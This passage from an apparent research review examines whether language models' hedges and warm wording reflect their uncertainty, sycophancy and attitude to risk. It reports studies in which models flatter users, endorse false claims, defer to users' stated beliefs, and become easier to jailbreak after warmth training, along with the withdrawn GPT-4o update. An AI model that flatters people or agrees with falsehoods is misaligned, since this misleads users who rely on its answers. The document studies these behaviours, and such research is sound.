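Predicting 0.9 when the actual share is 0.5 multiplies a model's credit by 1.84, compared with 2 for a perfect prediction. After this training, a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites the text with hedges that fit the numbers.

On a revised version of cMFG, averaged over ten sets of questions, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.60 to 0.84 and Qwen3-8B from 0.54 to 0.83. After rewriting, the scores were 0.82 and 0.83. Expressed confidence matched intrinsic confidence about equally well at every level of confidence, which a model could not achieve by hedging every answer the same way. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without the self-prediction, raised Llama to 0.77, but Qwen scored only 0.51. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with special prompts.

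This training can change a model's answers as well as the confidence attached to them. Llama's accuracy rose from 31% to 41%, probably because the reward included accuracy, while Qwen's rose only from 55% to 57%. The same paper also applied Faithful Uncertainty Tuning to both models. Llama's accuracy did not change, but Qwen's dropped from 55% to 38%, even though the method is designed to alter only the wording.

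Neither repair is designed to make a model decline questions it is likely to get wrong. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning is designed to preserve the range of answers, so a model that used to guess will still guess, but with a hedge. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues suggest that better self-assessment could support more reliable abstention, but *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gives reason for doubt. The study let models answer or abstain and varied the penalty for a wrong answer. The models' stated confidence was often informative, yet on a very difficult exam they abstained about as often under heavy penalties as under light ones.

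Stated confidence can still be related to abstention. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then decide whether to give a fictitious user the answer or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right. The two findings are compatible, because a model may decline the questions it rates lowest without declining more of them when errors have worse consequences. Both studies used explicit ratings, so they provide only indirect evidence about hedges in ordinary prose.

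### Caution that belongs to the source

When a model summarises a scientific paper, the right amount of caution depends on the paper's evidence, not on how sure the model is. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models stated results more broadly than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than earlier ones.

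Counting hedges would miss many of these errors. Suppose a paper reports that a drug may have reduced pain among 200 adults under 40. The summary "The drug may reduce pain" keeps the hedge but leaves out who took part, so it makes a broader claim than a summary that drops "may" but says the result came from 200 adults under 40.

Faithful hedging would not prevent such errors either. If a model produced the same overgeneralised sentence in all 20 samples, its intrinsic confidence would be 1, and stating the sentence without hedges would get a perfect score for faithfulness even though it overstated the paper's findings. The fall in hedging in machine-learning abstracts could also do practical harm if some of the lost hedges marked real limits in the results.

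### How much a high hedge rate shows

Two models can hedge equally often but differ in how well their hedges indicate uncertainty. Suppose each model is unsure of half its answers. The first hedges 70% of its unsure answers and 10% of the others, while the second hedges 40% of both. Both models hedge 40% of their answers overall. A hedge from the first model raises the chance that it is unsure of that answer from 50% to 87.5%, but a hedge from the second leaves the chance at 50%.

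With ordinary prompts, the models in these studies mostly hedge too little to resemble either model. When told to hedge, they come closer to the second model than a user would want, although Claude Sonnet 4's hedges did become useful warnings of errors on SimpleQA. A high hedge rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is epistemically cautious, meaning it limits its claims to what it has grounds to believe. The rate also depends on the questions. A well-informed model whose hedges matched its uncertainty would rarely hedge about the boiling point of water, and a low rate there would not mean it was reckless.

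The same applies to the chatbot that told the woman with the restaurant that it "may be worth" looking at the accounts. To test whether the phrase expressed doubt, someone could ask the model many times whether she should inspect them, then do the same with an equally practical question on which its answers vary. If it wrote "may be worth" as often when its advice stayed the same as when it varied, the hedge would be a habit of tone. Even if the hedge tracked the model's doubts perfectly, it wouldn't show whether the model would encourage her to invest.

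## Does warm, polite wording go with telling users what they want to hear?

Researchers have tested warmth more directly than hedging. They trained models to sound warmer, then counted how often the models endorsed a user's mistakes. The result depends on what counts as warmth in the training, because a chatbot could please the woman with the restaurant in at least four ways.

| Behaviour | Invented example | When it becomes sycophantic |
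|---|---|---|
| Polite phrasing | "Thank you for sharing this." | Not by itself |
| Praise | "You have a brilliant head for business." | When the model has no grounds for it |
| Validation of feelings | "It makes sense that you're excited to back a friend." | When it replaces a warning she needs |
| Agreement with a false claim | "You're right, restaurants are a safe investment." | Whenever the model could have known better |

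Only the last reply misstates a fact about investing. A good adviser could thank her, compliment her and acknowledge her excitement, then tell her not to invest her savings in the restaurant.

Some researchers use a wider definition of sycophancy. ELEPHANT, a benchmark that Myra Cheng and colleagues released in 2025, measures *social sycophancy*, or how much a model protects a user's "face" (self-image). Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, list its four dimensions: validating the user, giving advice indirectly, accepting the user's framing of a problem, and taking the user's side in a conflict. They report that models protect face significantly more than people do. An answer can therefore count as sycophantic on ELEPHANT even if everything in it is true. A correlation between warm wording and ELEPHANT scores may also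 arise partly because both measure wording.

### Separate tendencies inside a model

If one general tendency to please produced all these behaviours, weakening one of them should weaken the others. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) tested this for praise and agreement. It used simple sums and factual claims that the model got right when asked neutrally, so the model could not be agreeing out of ignorance. Repeating a user's false claim that 18 − 12 is 5 counts as *sycophantic agreement*, while repeating a user's correct claim that it is 6 counts as *genuine agreement*. *Sycophantic praise*, such as "You are brilliant", can accompany either answer.

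A language model processes text in successive layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. For each behaviour, the researchers calculated

direction = average activity with the behaviour − average activity without it

They compared these directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In the early layers, sycophantic and genuine agreement had almost the same direction (a similarity of about 0.99), as though the model represented only agreement itself. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, but partly recovered after layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to both kinds of agreement stayed below 0.2 in all layers.

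The researchers also tested whether the directions affect behaviour separately by adding each one to the model's activity while it answered. In Qwen3-30B, adding the direction for sycophantic agreement made the model accept more false claims, with little change in praise or genuine agreement. Adding the direction for praise produced more flattery but hardly any more agreement. Two smaller models showed the same pattern.

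These results are evidence against a single mechanism for praise and agreement, but the two could still have a common cause. A developer who rewards whatever users like could strengthen both, even if the model represents them separately. The researchers also built their examples so that praise accompanied both true and false claims, whereas praise and agreement may often occur together in real conversations. They did not test thanks or the validation of feelings.

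### What happens to the wording as flattery increases

Bohacek and colleagues provide some of the most detailed evidence on how wording varies with sycophancy. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer 25 prompts in which users describe themselves and ask for an opinion. The model then rewrote each answer three times to be more sycophantic and, separately, three times to be less so. This gave 175 answers at seven levels of sycophancy, from −3 to +3. The researchers counted polite words and hedges, and had another model rate each answer from 0 to 4 on several traits.

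| Measure | Level −3 | Level 0 | Level +1 | Level +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite words per 1,000 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Hedges per 1,000 | 5 | 6 | 1 | about 0 |
| Rated politeness | 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Rated flattery | 0.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Rated conformity with the user's beliefs | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The rate of polite words triples from the most dismissive answers to the most sycophantic, but nearly all of the increase comes before the neutral level. A count of polite words would therefore distinguish dismissive answers from neutral ones, but not neutral answers from sycophantic ones. Hedges are about as common in dismissive answers as in neutral ones, but almost disappear at the first step from neutral towards sycophancy. In this collection, a lack of hedges is a better sign of sycophancy than polite wording.

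The politeness ratings are also evidence against the idea that courtesy and sycophancy rise together. They peak at the neutral level, and the most sycophantic answers score as low as the most dismissive ones. This is probably because the extreme answers are caricatures. Some address the user as a supreme being, and others describe the model bowing to the floor, which few people would call polite. Real assistants flatter more subtly, so the figures for level +1 are more relevant, though even those answers got the maximum score for flattery. The rating model also judged the neutral answers to be sycophantic, giving them an average of 6 on a scale from −10 for extreme rejection to +10 for extreme sycophancy.

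Bohacek and colleagues describe the shifts in style as modest and conclude that the rewriting changed behaviour, not just style. That is true of flattery but doubtful for agreement. They looked for features of the model's internal activity that rose steadily with sycophancy. The combined strength of these features correlated at 0.75 with flattery and 0.33 with politeness, but only 0.03 with conformity to the user's beliefs. A detector built from them would find flattery but could easily miss a model that accepts a false claim without flattering the user. These correlations fit the separation between flattery and agreement that Vennemeyer and colleagues found, although the prompts used to measure them were about opinions and gave the model few factual errors to correct.

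A model that tries to please can still hedge. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) gives the example of an employee who is almost certain that a deal will fail. The employee tells a boss who is sure it will succeed that things "might not work out but there is still hope". The "might" softens an unwelcome truth, which ELEPHANT counts as indirectness. So hedges may become rarer when a model praises a user and more common when it is reluctant to contradict one. A model that does both could have an average hedge rate.

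### Agreement without courtesy

A model can also please a user by agreeing, without any warm or polite words. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models to approve everyday choices, such as naming a cat Luna, and told them to answer only yes or no. When the user stated a preference plainly ("I've settled on Luna"), agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. These choices, like the moral dilemmas that Han and colleagues used, have no correct answer.

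The user's phrasing had a large effect. Many newer models agreed *less* often with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with a neutral question. Claude Fable 5's agreement fell by 32 points when the user added "right?" and rose by 14 points when the user added "maybe?" instead. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, seem to contradict this, since in their study agreement generally rose with the user's certainty. They asked six models for one-word verdicts on moral conflicts, debate questions and pairs of answers, and nudged each model towards one verdict and then away from it. Their score is

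score = log₁₀(chance of a verdict when nudged towards it ÷ chance when nudged away)

On the moral conflicts, Mistral Large 3 averaged 0.52, which means it was about 3.3 times as likely to give a verdict when nudged toward it as when nudged against it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13, or about 1.3 times as likely.

The two studies are compatible if newer models have become less susceptible to one kind of leading question. Both found that plain statements of the user's view shift the answer, and Bhalla and Gligorić found that commands did so most consistently. A model that isn't swayed by "right?" may therefore still change its answer after "I've settled on it", and a test that uses only one phrasing could miss this. Telling a model not to be sycophantic is not a dependable fix, since the instruction made the problem worse in some of the six models.

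Parikh also ran the test on open models after each stage of training. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of a stated preference grew most sharply with DPO, from 19 to 42 points. Parikh's earlier census of one-word answers had found that the same model converged on favourite words mostly during instruction tuning, the stage before DPO. The verbal habit and the agreeableness therefore largely arose at different stages in this model, which counts against a common cause within post-training. However, the favourite words were ones like "serendipity" rather than polite phrases, and nobody has yet counted thanks and compliments at each stage.

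Comparing many models would show whether the warmer ones agree more. Botas and colleagues provide half of what such a comparison needs. They leave praise and validation aside and measure how far a model's support for a factual claim follows the user's apparent belief. They wrote about 11,000 prompts on 349 claims, some credulous and some sceptical, and screened out prompts that gave the model new evidence. Other models then judged how much confidence in the claim each prompt and each answer expressed. For each claim, the researchers fitted a line

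log-odds of the answer's confidence = constant + slope × log-odds of the user's confidence

The Pander Score is the average slope times 100. Suppose one user seems 80% sure of a claim and another 20% sure. Their log-odds are 1.39 and −1.39, or 2.77 apart. A model with a score of 28 would shift its answers by 0.28 × 2.77, or 0.78, enough to go from about 40% support for the claim to about 60%.

In August 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 28 for deference in conversation, the highest of the current flagship models, and Claude Fable 5 scored roughly zero. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be warm, so a developer can evidently aim for warmth without producing a model that defers on facts in ordinary conversation. But every model deferred more when users assigned a task that relied on a doubtful claim instead of discussing the claim, and Fable 5's score rose to 19. The study did not count courteous phrases,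 so it cannot show whether models with higher scores also sound warmer.

### Training five models to sound warmer

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher went beyond correlation by changing models' style and measuring the effect on their answers. They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public, containing 3,667 replies, and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each reply to be warmer while preserving its exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

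To check that the training worked, the researchers used an older model, GPT-2, to calculate whether a reply was more likely to follow phrases like "My friend said" than phrases like "The stranger said". By this measure, all five models became much warmer over two passes through the training data. Human raters also found them warmer than the original models.

The researchers then asked the original and warm models 500 questions each from three tests, on trivia, common falsehoods and medicine, and 125 questions about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The warm models made more errors on all four:

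| Questions | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

In a regression that controlled for the model and the test, the average increase was 7.43 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but that is well above the average for any of these tests, so it cannot be the typical effect on a plain question.

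The gap in error rates between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model. To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a mistaken belief to each question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was then 11 points higher than the originals', or 12.1 points higher if the message also expressed an emotion.

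Sycophancy explains only part of those 11 points. In the same analysis, the warm models made 6.8 points more errors even when the user expressed neither a belief nor an emotion, so only about 4 of the 11 points depended on the user's mistake. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a plain-language summary of the study, gives an example of an error that didn't depend on one. When a user asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack, without claiming that it does, most models say that this is a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

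After the training, the models' scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

### Did the rewriting change only the style?

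The training data changed more than polite phrasing, although the Oxford summary describes the change to a friendly tone as "cosmetic". Ibrahim and colleagues set out to increase expressions of empathy, words like "we", informal language and validating language, so the models learned to validate users as well as to sound friendly. The experiment shows that training a model to sound validating leads it to endorse more false beliefs, but not that training it only to say "thank you" would have the same effect.

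The rewriting may also have weakened some corrections, despite the instructions. The researchers compared 50 randomly chosen messages with the originals, which is too few to rule this out. If 1% of the 3,667 replies, or about 37, had lost a correction, a sample of 50 would include none of them about 60% of the time. Nobody knows whether so few examples would be enough to change a model's behaviour. A stronger test would compare the strength of the correction before and after rewriting in every reply where ChatGPT corrected a user.

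For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models. They were lower than the warm models' error rates in every condition, and significantly lower in 79% of conditions. In the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had run this control on only two models and reported significant differences in around 90% of conditions.

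The cold models show that fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't have to cause errors, at least in larger models. They can't show which part of the warm style caused the errors, because a cold reply lacks validation as well as friendliness. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the two styles may differ in more than warmth. The comparison is also weaker for GPT-4o, because the researchers had to lower the cold version's learning rate to keep training stable, and the lower rate may have changed the model less.

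They also gave three of the original models the warmth instructions in a system prompt, which a model receives before a conversation, instead of fine-tuning them. These models could not have learned to give way from badly rewritten training examples, yet accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in Qwen 32B and 12 points in Llama 70B when users stated false beliefs. This suggests that the models already associated warmth with giving way, perhaps because they learned from the writing of people, who often soften the truth to be kind. But the effect was generally smaller than with fine-tuning and varied between models and tests, so warm wording does not seem to inevitably produce false agreement.

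Training on warm replies that disagree with the user would be one way to separate warmth from agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using the replies of skilled therapists. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, built similar data to study a related problem. They found that warmth training makes models easier to *jailbreak*, or talk into producing harmful output, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had found no change in refusals. To test whether the warmth or the way the data was built caused this, Cheung and Yang rewrote the users' messages to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies. In such data, the model can stay friendly without going along with the user.

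### The missing control

The *Nature* study compared warm training with cold training, but not with training on the original replies. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues added this control in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They rebuilt the dataset from the same source at about ten times the size and fine-tuned three small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) on either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table shows the change in each score after fine-tuning, in percentage points, first for the original replies and then for the warm rewrites.

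| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (small version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| Trivia | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| Medicine | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |
| Honesty under pressure | −16 / −8 | +32 / +34 | −26 / −11 |

The last test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as true. On these four tests, the warm replies did not consistently do more damage than the original ones, and for DeepSeek they did less. Shi and colleagues conclude that warmth is not the root cause of the errors. They blame a mismatch between the training conversations and the tests, which mostly consist of single questions.

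That conclusion is well supported for small models but doesn't overturn the *Nature* result. Llama 8B is the only model that both studies fine-tuned. It was the one whose general knowledge declined in the *Nature* study, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not train a cold version of it. Perhaps small models lose accuracy after any training of this kind, while larger ones lose it only after warm training. GPT-4o might also have improved weak replies when it rewrote them to be cold, which would make cold training look less harmful than training on the originals. Testing both explanations would require training a large model on the original replies.

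The new study provides little evidence about sycophancy itself. On its multiple-choice sycophancy questions, the untrained models already sided with the user about 94–96% of the time, which left little room for warm training to increase the rate. The 11-point gap in the *Nature* study came instead from open-ended factual questions with a false belief attached.

In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o write new training answers to 4,803 prompts that matched the tests more closely. One version was warm throughout, while the other varied the tone by subject, for example firm with mistaken users and warm with distressed ones. Accuracy mostly held up with both versions, which supports their point about mismatched data. But warm answers reduced honesty under pressure in all three models, from 50% to 27% in Llama, 31% to 22% in Qwen and 68% to 55% in DeepSeek. The varied tone scored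 higher than the warm one in each model, at 42%, 51% and 62% respectively.

Constant warmth seems to do this harm even when the data are well matched, but with only 125 questions, the difference between the two DeepSeek versions could be chance. The experiment also doesn't isolate tone, because GPT-4o wrote each set of answers from scratch, so the firm ones may have contained more corrections, and there was no version in a neutral tone. In a separate trial, rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for empathy during reinforcement learning also made it more empathetic but worse at factual recall and honesty, though this was a single training run on one model.

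Prompts had mixed effects here too. Telling GPT-4o Mini to be warm in every answer cut its trivia score from 73% to 62%, but telling it to be warm about feelings and direct about facts gave its best trivia score. The prompt for constant warmth raised Llama 8B's arithmetic score from 39% to 65% but halved its medical reasoning score. Since the effect changed direction between subjects, it probably depends on other things in the prompt, such as how detailed it is.

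The finding about sadness has also not been clearly replicated. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions and compared models before and after the warm training on matched data. The remarks lowered trivia accuracy, averaged over the four emotions, by 4 points in the original Llama and 5 in the warm one, and by 4 points in the original DeepSeek and 1 in the warm one. If warm models were especially unreliable with emotional users, the warm versions should have lost noticeably more accuracy. However, an average over four emotions could hide an effect of sadness alone.

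### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case in a deployed product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, so several behaviours that researchers such as Vennemeyer and colleagues treat separately increased together. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the case as evidence that the trade-off between warmth and accuracy already affects real systems.

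The update added a reward based on users' ratings, which could have favoured compliments and agreement separately. That would explain the bad advice at least as well as the warmer tone does, and nothing in OpenAI's account shows that the tone caused it.

The change in tone that testers noticed before the launch was still a useful warning. But a single failure cannot show how reliable such warnings are, because that also depends on how often a model becomes warmer without becoming more sycophantic.

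## Do cautious words go with cautious choices?

Doubting an outcome is different from being reluctant to gamble on it. Two people may agree that a new restaurant has an even chance of surviving, yet only one of them invests her savings in it. A chatbot that hedges and adds warnings sounds both unsure and averse to risk, so researchers test how it treats risk separately, by offering it gambles and recording its choices.

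### What a stake reveals

In the simplest test, the model has $10 and can stake any part of it on an even chance of doubling the stake or losing it. If it stakes *x* dollars, it ends with either 10 + *x* or 10 − *x*:

average outcome = ½ × (10 + *x*) + ½ × (10 − *x*) = 10

A larger stake adds risk but no expected gain.

| Stake | After a win | After a loss | Who would choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
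| $0 | $10 | $10 | Someone averse to risk |
| $5 | $15 | $5 | Someone indifferent to risk, who could equally choose any other stake |
| $10 | $20 | $0 | Someone who likes risk |

Economists explain this through *utility*, or how much a sum of money is worth to the person deciding. For a risk-averse person, losing $5 removes more utility than winning $5 adds, so any stake makes her worse off. This is true whether she is slightly or extremely risk-averse, so the gamble cannot measure how averse she is.

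A gamble that pays people to take the risk can. Suppose the player has a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it:

expected gain per dollar = 0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67 = 0.155

Someone indifferent to risk would now stake the whole $10, and more risk-averse people would stake less. In a standard textbook case, where utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, a person who owned nothing but the $10 would stake 62 cents. However, the wording is ambiguous. "Two and a half times" could include the returned stake, in which case the gamble loses an average of 17.5 cents per dollar staked, and a model could refuse it without being risk-averse.

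### Training for good conduct

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, gave 30 models the even-chance gamble 100 times each. The models' average stakes ranged from $0.71 to the full $10. They then fine-tuned a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on about 180 examples of harmless, helpful and honest answers. After this tuning, the model's answers described it as risk-averse about 98% of the time, and its average stake fell from $6.98 to $1.82.

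Those models are now old. The latest version of the study, *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), covers 50 models, none newer than January 2025, and uses the gamble with a positive expected gain. It adds a choice among six options, from a certain $28 to an even chance of $2 or $70, and a decision about how to split money between a share fund and government bonds. The table shows the average results for Mistral 7B before and after each kind of tuning.

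| Tuned for | Stake out of $10 | Option chosen (1 safest, 6 riskiest) | Amount in shares (0–10) | Self-rated willingness to take risks (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 5.65 | 4.50 | 5.84 | 6.28 |
| Harmlessness | 3.62 | 4.05 | 5.40 | 6.27 |
| Helpfulness | 4.71 | 2.00 | 6.92 | 7.02 |
| Honesty | 3.77 | 2.00 | 6.26 | 6.03 |
| All three | 1.05 | 2.00 | 3.49 | 4.05 |

Tuning for all three qualities made the model more cautious on every measure. Tuning for only one had mixed effects, since the version tuned for helpfulness and the version tuned for honesty both invested more in shares than the original model did. Yet all four tuned versions described themselves as risk-averse in all 100 answers.

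Telling the models to love risk did not fully undo the change. The version tuned for all three rated its willingness to take risks at 6.22 instead of 4.05, but staked nothing. The harmless version staked $9.00, slightly more than the original model did under the same instruction. The honest version's self-rating changed much more than its stake. It rated itself 9.87 when told to love risk and 3.12 when told to avoid it, while its stake stayed between $4.01 and $4.33. Its investment in shares did change as instructed, so its words and choices were still partly linked.

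Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and small Llama and Qwen models. They estimate that a 10% rise in a model's score for ethical answers reduces its appetite for risk by 2–8%. The estimate is based on only five models, and repeated answers from the same model don't make that sample larger. GPT-4o's ethics score also barely changed. Tuning may have affected more than ethics. Mistral's accuracy on a sentiment-recognition test fell from 70% to 17%, and the version tuned for all three chose the second option every time, whichever attitude it had been told to adopt. It may have been answering "B" regardless of what the options were. Tuning the same models on the same small number of unrelated answers would show how much of the caution comes from the ethical content, as Shi and colleagues' control did for warmth.

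If the result holds, cautious words and cautious choices may have a common cause. Examples of harmless answers include refusals, so training on them could teach a model both to sound careful and to risk less. But the researchers told the models to reply with only a number or an option, so the replies contained no hedges to count.

In a further experiment, verbal caution may have been mistaken for cautious judgement. Mistral read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and predicted whether each company would increase its capital spending. Scores ran from −1 for a substantial decrease to 1 for a substantial increase. The original model averaged 0.124 and the version tuned for all three averaged 0.001. Ouyang and colleagues interpret this as excessive caution that could lead to underinvestment. But an answer of "no information is provided" scored 0, the same as a prediction of no change,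 so the tuned model may just have declined to guess more often.

### Is there a stable attitude to signal?

Hedges can signal a model's risk attitude only if it has one that lasts from one decision to the next, and we can't safely assume it does. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) points out that developers do not explicitly design language models to maximise expected payoff, and that the models do not necessarily behave like people.

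Ouyang and colleagues argue that each model has a stable "risk persona". The evidence for this is fairly good within a single task. When the researchers multiplied the sums of money by 10 or 100, the models' original ranking explained between 45% and 95% of the variation in their new ranking. The evidence is much weaker across tasks. Gemma 2 9B never staked anything on the gamble, but put about 70% of its money into shares. In the averages published for the 50 models, the stake correlates at −0.06 with the choice among six options and at 0.31 with the investment in shares, while those two correlate with each other at 0.22. Self-rated willingness to take risks correlates with the stake at only 0.08.

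Errors in the data may account for some of this. The study lists identical results for two Llama models of different sizes on three tasks. It also reports in one place that the original Mistral mostly called itself risk-neutral, and in another that it mostly called itself risk-loving. Even so, a model that avoids risk in one task may well accept it in another.

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, tested consistency within one kind of choice. They gave six models many pairs of lotteries and looked for a utility function *u* that would explain each model's choices. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over its outcomes, of probability × *u*(outcome). A model should then choose the riskier lottery with

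probability = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*k* × (expected utility of risky − expected utility of safe)))

where *k* measures how sensitive it is to the difference. The researchers tried many standard shapes for *u* and checked how often the best one predicted choices they had held back. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 94% |
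| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into Llama 8B | 60% |

The two instruction-tuned models therefore have something like a consistent attitude, at least towards lotteries. The functions fit the other models less well, either because those models choose partly at random or because they follow a rule that none of the functions describes. Wang and colleagues conclude that models trained with RLHF are among those that fit poorly. Their table does not really support this, because the last two models specialise in mathematics and reasoning, and the best-fitting model, the tuned Llama, also had preference training.

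All six models scored in the "average" band of a standard questionnaire about financial risk when asked neutrally, so the questionnaire did not reveal these differences. The tuned models, whose choices were the easiest to predict, changed their scores more than the base models did when told to be aggressive or cautious. Their attitude to risk was therefore consistent only under a given instruction.

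A model's statements about risk can also vary while its choices stay the same. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) gave two small models 400 descriptions of imaginary people and asked how each person felt about risk. Llama 3 8B labelled 44% of the men risk-loving but only 4% of the women. The researchers then had the models play each person and invest $10, and Llama put $6.33 into shares as a man and $5.11 as a woman. The models also chose between lotteries and sure sums. From these choices the researchers estimated the curvature of *u*, where a value above 1 indicates a taste for risk. Llama's averages were 1.218 for men and 1.219 for women. Liu and colleagues suggest that the lotteries may have been too complex for such small models, which would also explain why the gender difference disappeared.

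A careful personality doesn't guarantee careful choices either. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (Hartley, Hamill and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the models tested displayed higher conscientiousness and agreeableness but chose as though indifferent to risk.

### From choices back to words

*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2025) comes closest to connecting wording with choices, through an experiment on a model's internal activity. The researchers repeatedly asked Gemma 2 9B to pick one of two gambles, kept the winner and replaced the loser with a new gamble. Over 3,000 rounds, the gambles that the model preferred stayed in play longer, which gave a map of its preferences. The researchers then recorded the model's activity while it judged how appealing each gamble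 was, and calculated the direction in that activity that best predicted the map. Adding this direction to the model's activity should make it seek risk, and subtracting it should make it avoid risk.

They tested the method in three ways. First, the model made four choices between a gamble and a sure sum, such as an 80% chance of $4,000 or a certain $3,000. Steering moved its choices in the intended direction. Second, the model rated the risk of 150 real activities, including bungee jumping and cheating in an exam, and steering changed these ratings too. Third, the model completed sentences about the same activities, beginning with "I think". It used phrases such as "slightly risky" and "a minor offense" more often when steered towards risk, and more words of condemnation, such as "wrong", when steered away from it.

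This suggests that whatever guides a model's gambles can also affect its prose. But the researchers calculated a separate direction for each layer of the network, so the three effects didn't come from exactly the same one. Layer 39 was the most effective for choices and layer 8 for ratings, while the text was changed at the final layer. They also illustrated the effect on wording with word clouds and examples rather than counts of hedges. The directions may also represent approval more than risk. Everyone prefers a gamble with better odds of winning $100, so a map of preferences partly shows how attractive each gamble is. A model that finds everything more attractive would gamble more and also describe theft as less serious.

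Steering from words to choices worked much less well. Zhu and colleagues calculated another direction from vocabulary alone, as the average difference in the model's internal activity between words like "danger" and words like "safety". Steering with it had little effect on the model's choices. This result counts against the idea that a model's risk vocabulary and its gambles depend on the same internal direction, although words about risk are not hedges.

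The examples also show why hedges can be a poor sign of caution. The model hedged when steered towards risk, writing that cheating in an exam was a very bad idea but that "maybe you might get a slightly better grade". When steered away from risk, it wrote only that cheating "is wrong". A hedge weakens whatever claim it is attached to, whether that is a warning or a reassurance. The woman with the savings would be more likely to invest after reading "restaurants may be risky" than "restaurants are risky", but less likely to invest after reading "restaurants may be safe" than "restaurants are safe". A simple count of "may" would treat the two hedged sentences as equally cautious.

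### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to have compared how often models hedge in their writing with how they choose between gambles, using a large set of models. Such a study would need to collect writing and choices separately from each model.

To measure cautious wording, researchers could have the models advise users on risky decisions like the restaurant. They would count hedges on warnings separately from hedges on reassurances. They would also record how much money each model recommended investing, because a model may be more careful with a user's savings than with an imaginary $10 of its own. To measure cautious choices, they would give the models gambles with stated probabilities, so that knowledge of restaurants would not affect the result. They would vary the order of the options, the wording and the amounts of money. They would also ask each model to calculate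 the expected gains, to identify any that had misread the question.

A study of 50 models has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.39 at the usual 5% level. Detecting a correlation of 0.2 with the same chance would take about 194 models, and more if many of them came from the same few families. Unreliable measures of risk attitude make a correlation harder to detect. If the three choice tasks in *AI as Decision-Maker* are equally good measures of a single attitude, their average correlation of 0.16 implies that each correlates with that attitude at only about 0.4. Even if hedge rate tracked the attitude perfectly, a study with one task and 50 models could barely detect the correlation. Averaging the three tasks would raise the expected correlation to about 0.6.

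The study should also include tasks in which the models act, because a model that sounds cautious in chat may still act rashly. For example, researchers could give each model a job that goes faster if it deletes files it might need later, and record how often it makes a backup or asks permission before deleting anything.

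## If only the style is trained, do the values change?

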